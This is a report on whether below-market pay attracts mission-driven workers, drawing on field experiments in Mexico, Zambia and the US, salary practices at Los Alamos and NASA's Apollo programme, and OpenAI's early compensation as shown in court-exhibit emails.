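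All applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and interest in public service. Those at the higher-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, roughly the difference between the 50th and 58th percentiles. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on interest in public service, though they should have scored lower if low pay attracted more public-spirited applicants.

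The researchers then made job offers at random to eligible applicants. At the lower salary 43% accepted, compared with 58% at the higher one. Higher pay raised acceptance most for unattractive postings. Every extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary but made almost no difference at the higher one.

J-PAL suggests that other employers may also pay for the traits that make people public-spirited. If so, committed people tend to have good outside offers, and low pay drives them away too. But the study measured public spirit in an exam that people took to get a job, so they had good reason to look public-spirited. It also didn't follow the recruits to see how well they worked.

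Ashraf and colleagues cite a study of another employer that found the opposite. In that study (Deserranno, 2019), expecting higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to a nongovernmental organisation. The job combined health promotion with commercial activities, so high earnings may have made it look more like a sales job. If so, applicants respond to what the pay suggests about the job as well as to the money.

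### Advertising a career in Zambia

In 2010, Zambia created a new civil-service post for health workers who would visit households in remote areas, and Ashraf and colleagues tracked the recruits after they started work. The recruitment posters emphasised serving the community in half of the 48 districts, and the chance to move up to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in the other half. The posters didn't mention pay, and the job was the same in both groups.

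The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results, averaging 24.8 points, compared with 23.3 in the other districts. These applicants seemed slightly less public-spirited, although that difference could be due to chance. Local panels then chose whom to hire and gave exam results the most weight. The people they hired in the career districts had better exam results than those hired elsewhere but were equally public-spirited, as the theory predicts. If the panels had picked applicants at random, the people hired in the career districts would probably have been slightly less public-spirited than the others.

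After hiring, everyone received the same year of training and the same information about promotion, so differences in performance should reflect who had been attracted to the job. Over 18 months, the career recruits made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of underweight children under five was 25% lower. Measured traits such as exam results explained less than half of the difference in visits, so the career posters must also have attracted people with useful qualities that the researchers didn't measure.

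The career recruits did not leave sooner, either. About 18% of health workers dropped out, with no difference between the groups, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied to train for a higher-level profession. But an ambitious health worker in rural Zambia has few other job options, unlike an ambitious AI researcher. More than half of the adults who qualified for the health job had been out of work or in unpaid work during the previous year.

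### Combining pay with purpose

*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) reports an experiment that varied both pay and purpose. The researchers set up a real data-entry company and advertised in 12 American cities. The company sent the 1,103 people who replied a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and in some of the letters it added that it worked for charities and charged them only what the work cost. The table gives the share of people in each group who then applied.

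| Hourly pay | Letter without the charitable work | Letter with the charitable work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Mentioning the charitable work raised applications about three-quarters as much as paying an extra $4 an hour did. The company then hired 170 applicants, chosen largely at random, to record details from street photographs. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that those recruited with the charitable message needed 15% less time per photograph. These workers also put a higher value on their own time, which suggests the message attracted people with better alternatives.

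Higher pay brought in more accurate workers, who produced enough extra good work that each unit of output cost the company almost the same at $15 an hour as at $11. Combining higher pay with the charitable message improved speed by more than the sum of their separate effects. An employer that cut pay because its mission was attractive would lose that benefit.

### Do these results conflict?

Some of these results only seem to conflict. The Zambian experiment varied the message but not the pay, so it shows that ambition and public spirit can go together, but not what would have happened at a higher salary. In the American experiment, the charitable message attracted better workers at both pay levels, so that result supports advertising a mission whether or not low pay is a useful filter.

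The experiments that changed pay gave conflicting results. The workers who chose 80 cents worked harder than those who chose $1.20, but the lower salary in Mexico attracted applicants who were less able and no more public-spirited, and $11 an hour attracted less accurate workers than $15. The most likely explanation is that workers had the same outside offers in the first experiment but different ones in the other two. When outside offers vary, low pay attracts people with poor alternatives as well as people who are committed. Outside offers for AI researchers range from an academic salary to several million dollars a year, so the results from Mexico are probably a better guide to what an AI institute should expect.

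All of this work was more routine than research. Searching harder for letters turns up more of them, but working harder on a bad research idea may produce nothing useful. Differences in ability probably matter more in research, so losing the ablest people does more harm. Commitment may matter more too, because managers can count household visits but may not know for years whether a researcher chose an important problem or just an interesting one. An institute can at least judge ability from published work and code, so it is in a good position to pay more and still choose carefully.

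### The debate inside AI safety

Many nonprofits that work on AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. As salaries at these organisations rose, some members worried that high pay would attract people who didn't share the movement's values. Researchers choose which questions to study and managers choose whom to hire, so a few uncommitted people could gradually change an organisation's direction. One proposal was to be wary of salaries above about $150,000, or well above the market rate.

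Critics replied that accepting low pay and sharing the movement's values are different things. Some very committed people won't work for much less than they could earn elsewhere, while many people in ordinary charities would accept a low salary without caring about effective altruism. Survey research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to give to others and interest in giving effectively. Others objected that this is fairly high for personality research and that the survey measures weren't designed to answer the question.

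The critics wanted to assess people's values directly, such as by looking at how they reason about which problems matter. Defenders of lower pay answered that applicants can learn to say the right things, so willingness to accept less is useful additional evidence. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how well the employer knows what the applicant could earn elsewhere. Some people in the movement had taken pay cuts of well over 70%. For some early-career staff in Britain, a nonprofit linked to effective altruism was the best-paying job they could get. Accepting the same modest salary would be strong evidence of commitment only for the first group, because the second gave up no pay to take it.

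Anthropic's focus on safety could make its pay lower or higher than OpenAI's. People who care about safety should be willing to accept less to work there, which pushes pay down. But there are fewer of them, and they may be worth more to the company if they work harder or use better judgment, which pushes pay up. Caring about the mission could matter even if top researchers everywhere are already highly motivated, because someone can be motivated to hit performance targets without caring whether the work serves the mission, and much of what engineers do is hard to measure.

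The answer probably depends on how many good researchers would take a large pay cut to work on safety. If there are too few, Anthropic has to pay enough to attract the next person it needs. Its high average pay suggests that it can't rely on low pay to select committed people. Its interview question about worthless stock lets it learn about candidates' motives while still paying them well.

### People who can't afford to take the job

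Low pay also filters people by wealth. Suppose two researchers care equally about AI safety and both have lab offers of £400,000. One has saved £1 million from an earlier lab job, while the other has debts and supports her parents. The first can take the institute's £120,000 with little change to his life, but the second may have to decline. An employer that treats acceptance as proof of commitment would wrongly conclude that she is less committed.

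Gies College of Business reports that Chen and colleagues saw this problem too. They expect below-market pay to have weaker benefits in jobs that pay well below $75,000, the level at which they assume people can comfortably meet their basic needs. The institute's salary of £120,000 is well above that, but it could still rule out someone with large debts, several dependants or no family money to help with a home in London. A junior post at a small nonprofit could exclude many more people.

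## Why did scientists join the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and what were they paid?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, are famous cases of a government recruiting top scientists and engineers for a mission. Neither is good evidence that such people will accept a large pay cut. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, mostly kept the pay they already had. NASA, the American space agency, struggled to match industry's pay for senior staff, but about nine in ten of the people working on its programmes in the mid-1960s were employed and paid by contractors.

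### How Los Alamos set salaries

Los Alamos opened in New Mexico in the spring of 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The site was an army post, but the University of California employed the civilian staff under a government contract. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, 1961) describes how the laboratory set civilian pay. Hawkins handled the laboratory's relations with the army post and later its draft deferments, and he finished this official history in 1946.

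Scientists were paid under one of two rules. Under the first, "no loss no gain", recruits kept their previous salaries. Universities normally paid for a ten-month year, so academics received twelve-tenths of their old pay for working all twelve months. A professor on $4,000 a year would have got $4,800, which is still $400 a month. The second rule covered many of the younger scientists and based pay on their degrees and the years since they had earned them. This scale came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of America's wartime research, so a young physicist could expect similar pay on other OSRD projects.

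Most scientists therefore earned about as much as they had in their old jobs, but some lost money in less obvious ways. Salaries above $400 a month (about $90,000 a year at today's prices) were practically frozen until 1945. The personnel director proposed a system of raises in June 1943, but approval took until February 1944, and until then the laboratory had no way to promote anyone. Someone who would have received a 10% raise elsewhere was therefore earning 9% less than they could have. Many scientists also worked much longer than the official 48-hour week, and the contract did not allow overtime pay.

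Basing pay on people's last jobs caused a lot of trouble. Recruits from industry earned more than academics, and technicians often earned more than the younger scientists because the laboratory had to pay them the going rate. Hawkins calls salary policy the personnel department's greatest single difficulty. He partly blames the army's contracting officer, who could veto salary decisions but worked in Los Angeles and knew the laboratory's problems only in outline.

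Some of the technical staff were soldiers. As the army drafted more young scientists and technicians, it assigned some of them to Los Alamos through the Special Engineer Detachment. In May 1945, 29% of its soldiers had college degrees, and several had doctorates. Most had arrived with a rank no higher than technician fifth grade, for which the Pay Readjustment Act of 1942 set base pay at $66 a month. A third of the unit could rise to technician third grade, which paid $96 a month. The army fed and housed the soldiers, but it had no quarters for their wives, and security rules prevented the wives from living in nearby towns.

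These soldiers earned far less than the civilians they worked with. But a drafted chemist would usually have earned the same army pay elsewhere, so he also gave up almost no pay by working there.

Los Alamos was a small part of the bomb project, and its pay rules may not have applied at the much larger plants that made uranium and plutonium. The Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, left Los Alamos out of its general history of recruitment and wages and covered it in a separate book.

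### How recruiters found people

By 1943, most American scientists were already doing war work, and many who wanted to join had commitments they couldn't break. Oppenheimer did much of the early recruiting in person. He started with teams that had been studying fast neutrons under him at the universities of California, Minnesota and Wisconsin and at Stanford and Purdue. Robert Wilson brought another group from Princeton. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, helped get others released from their projects.

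These groups also brought their equipment. Wilson's team took apart a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) at Harvard and shipped it to New Mexico, and the Wisconsin group brought two accelerators of another type. Hawkins says this allowed research to begin much earlier. Moving whole groups also made the decision to join easier for each member, who could keep working with the same colleagues.

Many of the scientists were on leave from universities and could expect to go back. From September 1944, the laboratory offered them six-month contracts that, if the project ended, continued until the start of the next academic year. This protected them from being out of work before term began.

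Secrecy was little obstacle to recruiting senior scientists. Those who had worked on the bomb already knew what the laboratory was for, and its staff knew most of the others they wanted. Many were eager to come. Junior scientists were harder to find because the laboratory needed many and security rules prevented recruiting trips to universities. It had to work through intermediaries such as M. H. Trytten of the National Roster of Scientific and Technical Personnel, who spent part of his time visiting universities and hiring young scientists. These recruits can't have known much about the mission when they accepted.

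Recruits could learn much more after they arrived. In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber gave new staff a series of lectures on what was known about the bomb. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could also attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems and progress. The army normally protected secrets by telling people only what they needed to know for their own work, but many of the scientists had seen this delay other war research and strongly opposed it. The compromise was to allow open discussion inside the laboratory but severely restrict contact with the outside.

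The founders had planned for about 100 scientists, but the working population doubled roughly every nine months. Housing never caught up, which made hiring harder. The laboratory recruited from other parts of the Manhattan Project. In late 1944, a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology had nearly finished its own research, so Oppenheimer arranged for it to take on part of the bomb work in California, with its own staff and workshops. The laboratory gained an experienced team without having to move it to New Mexico.

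### Why they came

Hawkins's book is a limited guide to motives because, as he admits, an official history has to leave out many subjective factors. But he reports that among scientists, interest in the work and a sense of its importance largely overcame the disadvantages of isolation. Until the autumn of 1944, staff could not travel outside the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, censors read their mail. Early arrivals lived in crowded guest ranches and commuted over a bad road in unreliable cars.

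Because pay at Los Alamos was about the same as in their old jobs, scientists came if they valued the mission, the physics and the colleagues more than the freedom and comfort they gave up. Nobody estimated what that sacrifice was worth in money, so we can't tell how much pay they would have given up.

Technicians and office staff were harder to find than scientists and more put off by the laboratory's isolation. The laboratory later paid a bonus to machinists who came without their families. The second volume of *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) mentions incentive pay of $100 a month in the machine shops, which may be the same bonus.

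Technicians knew less about the mission than scientists did, since most could not attend the colloquium and recruiters could not tell them what they would be building. They were also in demand throughout the war industries. Even a patriotic machinist had good reason to ask for more money to take a job of unknown purpose on a remote plateau. Technicians' pay demands therefore don't show that they cared less about the mission than scientists did.

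Fear of a German bomb was probably the strongest motive for many senior physicists. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several leading scientists at Los Alamos, including Hans Bethe, Felix Bloch and Emilio Segrè, had left careers in Europe because of fascism. In *Oppenheimer Replies*, Oppenheimer (1954) recalled a "continuing, smoldering fury" about the treatment of Jews in Germany, where he had relatives, but he was explaining his interest in politics from late 1936, not his decision to take the job. President Roosevelt appealed to similar feelings in a June 1943 letter that Oppenheimer read out at a colloquium, thanking the scientists for their personal sacrifices and saying that American science would be equal to whatever the enemy was planning.

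The physics and the colleagues were attractions in themselves. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr first visited Los Alamos in December 1943, he found many of his former students there. Probably few places have ever had so many good physicists working on one problem, and a young researcher might have wanted to join them whatever they were building.

The draft also gave young men a strong reason to do war research, but a weaker reason to choose Los Alamos in particular, because other war projects could get deferments too. The average age of the laboratory's scientific and technical staff was under 30, so most of the men were liable for military service, and the laboratory tried hard to get them deferred. In February 1944, the War Department stopped deferring its contractors' employees under 22. The laboratory's youngest scientists then had to join the army, which assigned them back to Los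 Alamos as soldiers.

### People who declined or left early

Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to become associate director, though money had little to do with his refusal. He thought his radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would do more to win the war, and he disliked the idea of a bomb as the culmination of three centuries of physics. He agreed to be a consultant, and Hawkins records that he later became heavily involved.

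Edward Condon of Westinghouse, one of the laboratory's first administrators, left in May 1943 after a few weeks, largely because he objected to the security rules. Another early administrator, W. R. Dennes, left in July. According to Hawkins, both arrived without having fully decided to stay.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. Hardly any of his colleagues left, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. If fear of a German bomb had been their only motive, many more would presumably have left. But the war with Japan was still on, the bomb was nearly ready, and most people don't abandon years of work just before it is finished.

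### What happened after the war

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, Los Alamos no longer had a wartime deadline or an enemy to defeat, and it soon had trouble keeping its staff. Truslow and Smith report that some people wanted to stay but had commitments elsewhere, and others no longer cared about the laboratory's future once the war was won. The staff also disagreed about the laboratory's purpose. Some wanted to keep designing weapons, some wanted only peaceful research, and some thought it should become a monument.

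Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer in October, set out to build a permanent staff. He stopped paying for departing employees' journeys home, which forced people to decide whether to stay. The laboratory also started lectures for junior staff. About 700 people attended, and about 130 earned college credit. Many senior scientists left during the first year, but some returned as consultants. A water shortage in the winter of 1945–46 probably led others to leave. The laboratory had to replace about 1,600 soldiers as the army discharged them.

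It now had to use pay to attract people. In February 1946, it adopted a new salary scale that offered more to people who had earned higher salaries elsewhere. That summer's nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll were unpopular with scientists, so it also had to pay a premium to staff its part in them.

Two changes in August 1945 could each explain why the laboratory raised its pay. The original mission ended, and universities and companies could compete for scientists again. The higher pay therefore doesn't establish that people had accepted their wartime pay for the sake of the mission. Even the premium for Bikini was partly compensation for serving overseas.

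### Who worked on Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's civil service staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, and the agency's leaders decided early on to rely on outside researchers and technicians as well, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

The contractor workforce soon became much larger than NASA's own. The staff totals below were calculated from figures in Levine (1982), *Managing NASA in the Apollo era*, which gives the number of scientists and engineers in each group and their share of its total staff.

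| Mid-year | NASA staff | Contractor staff | NASA scientists and engineers | Contractor scientists and engineers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 10,000 | 37,000 | 3,500 | 7,300 |
| 1963 | 30,000 | 218,000 | 11,000 | 48,200 |
| 1965 | 34,000 | 376,000 | 13,500 | 72,600 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,000 | 13,715 | 51,350 |

These figures cover all of NASA's work, not just Apollo. In mid-1964, about 50,000 scientists and engineers were working on human spaceflight, and only 5,450 of them were NASA employees.

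NASA's own engineers mostly planned the programmes and supervised the companies that built the rockets and spacecraft. NASA said it contracted out so much because the programme was growing too fast to rely on civil servants alone, companies already had people with the right skills, and it preferred to let contractors absorb the rises and falls in staffing.

Contracting out also got around the limits on government pay. Levine quotes a writer who pointed out in 1961 that the government was paying people indirectly what it refused to pay them directly. An engineer could leave NASA for a contractor and earn more, still at public expense, without giving up work on the Moon landing.

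### What NASA could pay

NASA inherited its pay problem from its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which could not compete with industry for the best engineers after the Second World War. In 1947, Congress allowed the defence secretary to fill 45 scientific and professional posts at $10,000 to $13,000 a year, as much as the highest-ranking officials earned. NACA got ten such posts in 1949 and could have up to 90 by 1958.

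Even so, between January 1955 and early 1960, NACA and then NASA lost more than 250 people in the middle and upper grades, with a median of 11 years' service. Three companies hired 73 of them. Levine puts the median raise for executives who moved to industry at $1,000 to $3,000. For someone earning $13,000, turning down such a raise would have meant earning only 7% to 19% less than in industry. People in most of the studies described earlier were willing to give up roughly that much for work they found more worthwhile, yet NACA lost enough people to alarm its leaders. Levine doesn't report how many similar people stayed, so we can't work out what share found the gap too large.

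The 1958 law that created NASA gave it more freedom over hiring and pay. Its Administrator could appoint up to 260 scientists, engineers and administrators outside the normal civil service rules and set their salaries, up to $19,000 for most and $21,000 for ten. These "excepted positions" were a forerunner of the special pay rules for specialists in today's British civil service. The government's chief auditor ruled that NACA's existing special posts counted towards the 260, which reduced the number of new ones. Congress raised the limit to 290 in 1960, partly to make room for senior staff from the army's rocket programme, and to 425 in 1961 for the Moon landing.

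Excepted positions paid little more than ordinary civil service jobs at the top grade. Before a reform in 1962, that grade paid $18,500. Most excepted positions could pay at most $500 more, and even $21,000 was only 14% more. But the Administrator could hire people quickly, pay them near the top of the scale from the start and rearrange senior jobs without asking Congress. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, treated these positions as his own resource for shaping the agency.

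Excepted positions rarely made up more than 2% of NASA's workforce. Webb asked for 750 in October 1962, but the Bureau of the Budget, which managed federal spending for the president, refused. He instead had to use a new category of senior scientific posts that had no fixed limit but needed approval from the Civil Service Commission. By mid-1966, NASA had just over 700 employees in the top grades.

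This freedom shrank over time. NASA's research centres came to see the excepted positions as theirs and expected to fill every vacancy. A 1964 law fixed the titles of the most senior jobs, so Webb needed new legislation to change them. In 1966, the Civil Service Commission began asking agencies to show how each new senior post served President Johnson's Great Society, a programme of social reforms. It also questioned why NASA needed more senior people when its programmes weren't changing much.

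The 1962 reform raised the top ordinary salary to $20,000, but senior pay still didn't match the private sector's. NASA had the most trouble recruiting where competition was strongest. In the early 1970s, it tried to hire more black scientists and engineers, but most could earn considerably more in industry than NASA could legally offer.

### How NASA found its people

Like Los Alamos, NASA took over whole groups. It got scientists from the Naval Research Laboratory and Wernher von Braun's rocket team from the army, along with 12 special posts known as the "German positions". It also borrowed military officers, usually for three years. It had 77 at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966, including Samuel Phillips, who managed the Apollo programme. These officers were especially useful because they didn't count towards NASA's staff limit. Many later left the armed forces for jobs in industry,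 so a tour at NASA was probably good for their careers.

NASA's leaders recruited senior people personally. Webb recalled that he and his two closest colleagues, Hugh Dryden and Robert Seamans, had each helped bring capable associates into senior positions (NASA, 2023). From 1962, NASA also had its own civil service examination, which gave it almost complete control over professional hiring.

The mission seems to have attracted people from industry. Among the scientists and engineers NASA hired in 1963–64, 41% came from industry, up from 32% in 1961–62. The share from elsewhere in the federal government fell from 40% to 29%, while 23% came from universities and colleges, mostly as new graduates. Levine credits the mission with attracting some of the best engineers in the country.

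Levine gives no figures for what these recruits had earned before or could have earned elsewhere. Some may have taken a pay cut to work on the Moon landing, while others may have received a raise or wanted a more secure job.

### What happened when the budgets fell

NASA's workforce began to shrink well before the first Moon landing in July 1969. By mid-1968, NASA had about 44% fewer contractor staff than in 1965. Designing and building the rockets and spacecraft took far more people than flying them, and Congress had approved few large projects to follow Apollo.

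NASA cut its own staff later and by much less, abolishing 2,850 permanent positions between July 1967 and June 1969. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, where von Braun's team had developed the Saturn rockets, was the worst affected of the large centres. Its permanent staff fell from 7,272 to 6,149.

Civil service rules made the cuts more damaging. An employee who lost a job could often take the place of someone more junior, so one dismissal might force three or four people to change jobs. Some managers ended up working alongside people they had supervised. At Marshall, turnover among research and development staff tripled in a year. Younger scientists and engineers were especially likely to leave, perhaps because they could find work at the army's arsenal nearby. Von Braun thought the worst effect was that the cuts broke up teams that had taken years to develop.

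NASA could replace only about half of the people who left in the 1968 financial year, and about two in five the year after. It hired 925 college students in 1966 but fewer than 200 in 1970. The average age of its staff rose, and union membership grew at some centres. In an internal report, staff at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston described the dismissals as a sign to every employee, including those whose jobs were safe, that the centre or the agency had serious problems.

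A mission may persuade people to join, but they are less likely to stay if they doubt the employer will last. People with the best outside offers can leave most easily. A public laboratory whose budget depends on an annual vote could lose good people before it makes any cuts.

### Which of these conditions exist in AI today?

Several conditions helped the two projects to recruit, and only some of them apply to AI.

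| Condition | Los Alamos | Apollo | AI today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak outside offers | Yes. Most alternatives were other war work or the army. | Only partly. Industry paid more, but usually by a modest amount. | No. Private labs pay far more than public employers. |
| A named adversary or deadline | Germany, then Japan. | The Soviet Union, and the end of the decade. | Countries compete, but researchers share no agreed enemy or date. |
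| Prestige | High among physicists, though the work was secret. | Very high and public. | Private labs have much of it. |
| A large budget | Yes. | Yes, until the late 1960s. | Private labs have one. A public laboratory would need a government to provide it. |
| A limited term | Many scientists were on leave until the war ended. | Yes for borrowed officers and many contractors, but not for most civil servants. | Possible, through fixed-term posts or leave. |

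The biggest difference between these projects and public-interest AI work today is in the outside offers available to recruits. The Manhattan Project could match a physicist's old salary because the war had suspended most of the competition for physicists, and federal wage controls limited what private employers could pay. NASA faced real competition, but the raises that drew its executives away were small enough that higher salaries could close much of the gap. Matching the pay of someone from OpenAI's British subsidiary could cost a government more than £2 million a year, and an ordinary public salary would mean a far larger pay cut than most recruits to either project had to accept.

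A shared adversary would also be harder to find. A physicist who feared a German bomb could not do much about it by working for an American company instead of the government. People who fear that AI will be dangerous can choose a private lab with a safety mission, and some would rather slow AI down than join any project to build more of it. This is a problem for any proposal for an international AI laboratory modeled on the Manhattan Project.

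Governments have more control over budgets. Los Alamos spent more than $1 million on equipment and supplies in May 1945, compared with a June payroll of about $300,000. Staff could call on a cargo plane from anywhere in the country for the most urgent orders. A public laboratory could attract AI researchers who care about the research itself by offering them more computing power than a private lab. If it offered much less, they would have to give up both pay and the means to do their best work.

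A limited term makes a pay cut easier to accept, but only if people can return to a good job afterwards. Many Los Alamos scientists had university posts waiting for them. An AI researcher who leaves a private lab gives up unvested shares and may not get the same job back. Private labs could grant leave for public service and let shares keep vesting during it, but they would then be paying staff to work for someone else.

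## How did OpenAI recruit as a nonprofit, and why did it start offering equity?

In May 2015, Sam Altman first suggested to Elon Musk what became OpenAI, calling it a Manhattan Project for AI. Unlike Los Alamos, OpenAI had to compete with companies that could bid freely for the same scientists. It opened as a nonprofit that December and hired several of the field's most sought-after researchers. It began giving its staff equity a little over three years later.

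The evidence on what OpenAI offered recruits is unusually good because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and the founders' private emails about pay became court exhibits. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that OpenAI published itself.

### The founders' pitch

At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which funds startups in batches and takes a small stake in each. He thought he could get many of the 50 or so best AI researchers if a nonprofit owned the technology but the people building it could still earn what they might at a successful startup. A nonprofit has no shares to give employees, so he proposed a competitive salary plus YC stock. The stock could make a researcher rich, but Altman thought it would reduce the conflict of interest because its value wouldn't depend on what she built.

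By November, Greg Brockman, a co-founder who did much of the hiring, was sending out offers of $175,000 a year. A separate letter promised each recruit 0.25% of every YC batch they were present for. Musk objected that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He preferred a cash bonus convertible into stock in YC or perhaps SpaceX, his rocket company. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

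YC stock gave researchers no financial reason to rush out a product, but also none to care whether OpenAI succeeded. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the stock would act much like a fixed wage, so researchers' motivation would have to come from the mission.

Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman were still exchanging drafts of the announcement. In them, they wrote that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and that they hoped the best researchers would care more about OpenAI's goal and structure. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

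Openness was part of the appeal too. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead OpenAI's research, wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. He also thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Some recruits may therefore have accepted lower pay partly for a freedom to publish that the founders already expected to restrict.

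### Counter-offers from established labs

On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make very large counter-offers to everyone joining OpenAI. He told Musk that he thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he wanted to pay each of them $100,000 to $200,000 more a year to show that OpenAI would look after them. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counter-offers.

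Brockman described the resulting pay scheme to Musk in February 2016. The founding team got $275,000 plus the YC stock. New recruits would get $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take in cash or stock. The bonus could fall to zero or rise well above the target depending on their performance. Brockman, Sutskever and one other person had separate arrangements.

Brockman valued the stock cautiously, discounting its expected payout by 20% for each year until people could sell it. He expected $125,000 worth of stock to pay out about $750,000 in eight years (750,000 × 0.8⁸ is about 126,000). That $125,000 corresponded to 0.12% of YC, so a founding member's 0.25% would have been worth about $260,000 a year if it covered the same batches, bringing their total pay to about $535,000.

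OpenAI's lower pay made recruiting difficult almost at once. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered one of the two best scientists OpenAI didn't yet have, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. He had said that money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco area. Brockman also suspected that OpenAI had lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month and Google paid about $11,000.

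Brockman asked Musk whether to keep the offer as it was and let Tulloch join only if he was excited enough to take the pay cut. Musk told him to offer more, and to revisit the pay of existing staff later if necessary. After about three months of hiring, OpenAI was already in the same position as the institute that needs researcher D in the earlier example.

Wojciech Zaremba, another early researcher, told *Wired* in April 2016 about an offer he considered "borderline crazy". Brown attributes the offer to OpenAI in *Elon Musk-Linked OpenAI is Paying Researchers Huge Money to Save Humanity*, but it almost certainly came from a competitor. Two months earlier, Brockman had told Musk that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000. Zaremba was probably describing an offer he had turned down.

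### What OpenAI paid in 2016

OpenAI spent $11 million in 2016, its first full year, according to its tax filing. Brown reports that about $7 million of this went to pay and benefits for 52 employees, while MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* puts it slightly above $7 million. Sutskever received more than $1.9 million. Goodfellow, who joined in March, received more than $800,000, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who joined in June, received $425,000.

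Sutskever alone therefore took about 27% of the payroll. Without him and Goodfellow, about $4.3 million remains for 50 people, or $86,000 each.

That average is too low to be a typical annual salary. OpenAI grew quickly during 2016, so many of the 50 worked there for only part of the year, and some were probably interns. Someone on $175,000 a year who started in early July would have received about $86,000 by the end of December. Brockman later said OpenAI had about 40 staff at the beginning of 2017, so the 52 probably include people who had already left. The $7 million may also exclude YC stock, which came from a different organisation.

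Goodfellow worked at most ten months of the year, so his $800,000 corresponds to at least $960,000 a year, unless part of it was a one-time signing bonus. Brockman had suggested in February that OpenAI use such bonuses. Either way, Goodfellow received far more than the $275,000 salary Brockman had first planned to offer him.

### How large were the pay cuts?

Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI" because he believed in the mission. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had declined $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Memories of a ten-year-old offer can be unreliable, but his is consistent with the emails. In 2016, Brockman worried that Google would offer Goodfellow the kind of sums it had offered Sutskever, and in 2017 he said Sutskever had in effect contributed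 millions by leaving Google.

The table compares the pay in the emails, the tax filing and this testimony.

| Researcher | Yearly pay elsewhere | OpenAI's pay or offer | Pay discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zaremba | About $1.25 million, offered verbally by Facebook | $275,000 plus YC stock | 78%, or 57% counting the stock |
| Sutskever | $6 million, offered by Google | Over $1.9 million in 2016 | About 68% |
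| Tulloch | $800,000, current pay at Facebook | $300,000, including target bonus | 63%, not yet accepted |
| John Schulman | $250,000, offered by DeepMind | $275,000 plus YC stock | None |
| Goodfellow | $765,000, current pay at Google | Over $800,000 for part of 2016 | None compared with his old pay |

Two of these researchers gave up more than half of what they could have earned, far more than the experiments and surveys described earlier measured. Two others gave up little or nothing. Schulman thought he could have negotiated DeepMind's offer up to $300,000, but OpenAI's package was worth more than that if the stock had any real value. Goodfellow may have accepted a discount by turning down a larger counter-offer from Google, but Brockman recorded only his old pay.

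These were also the people OpenAI most wanted, so their choices are weak evidence of what it could have expected from the next 50 recruits. The mission was not their only reason to accept less money, since they also got to help found a laboratory, choose their colleagues and publish their work.

They may also have hoped to become rich later. Altman's first message to Musk about the project mentioned startup-like compensation if it worked. In September 2017, during negotiations over a possible for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They regretted this, and in the same message they said they would give up their equity to keep working with Musk.

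If the $6 million offer and his 2016 pay are typical of those years, Sutskever gave up about $4 million a year, or $12 million between OpenAI's launch and the arrival of equity in 2019. By his testimony, his stake in the company is now worth about $7 billion. He couldn't have counted on that in 2015, so it doesn't make his original decision selfish. But the 68% discount measures how much income he was willing to risk, not how much he ultimately lost.

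### Why donations were not enough

In 2017, while training AI to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers found that they needed far more computing power than expected. In July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year, more than OpenAI's entire spending in 2016. He thought the hardware for human-level AI would ultimately cost somewhat less than $10 billion.

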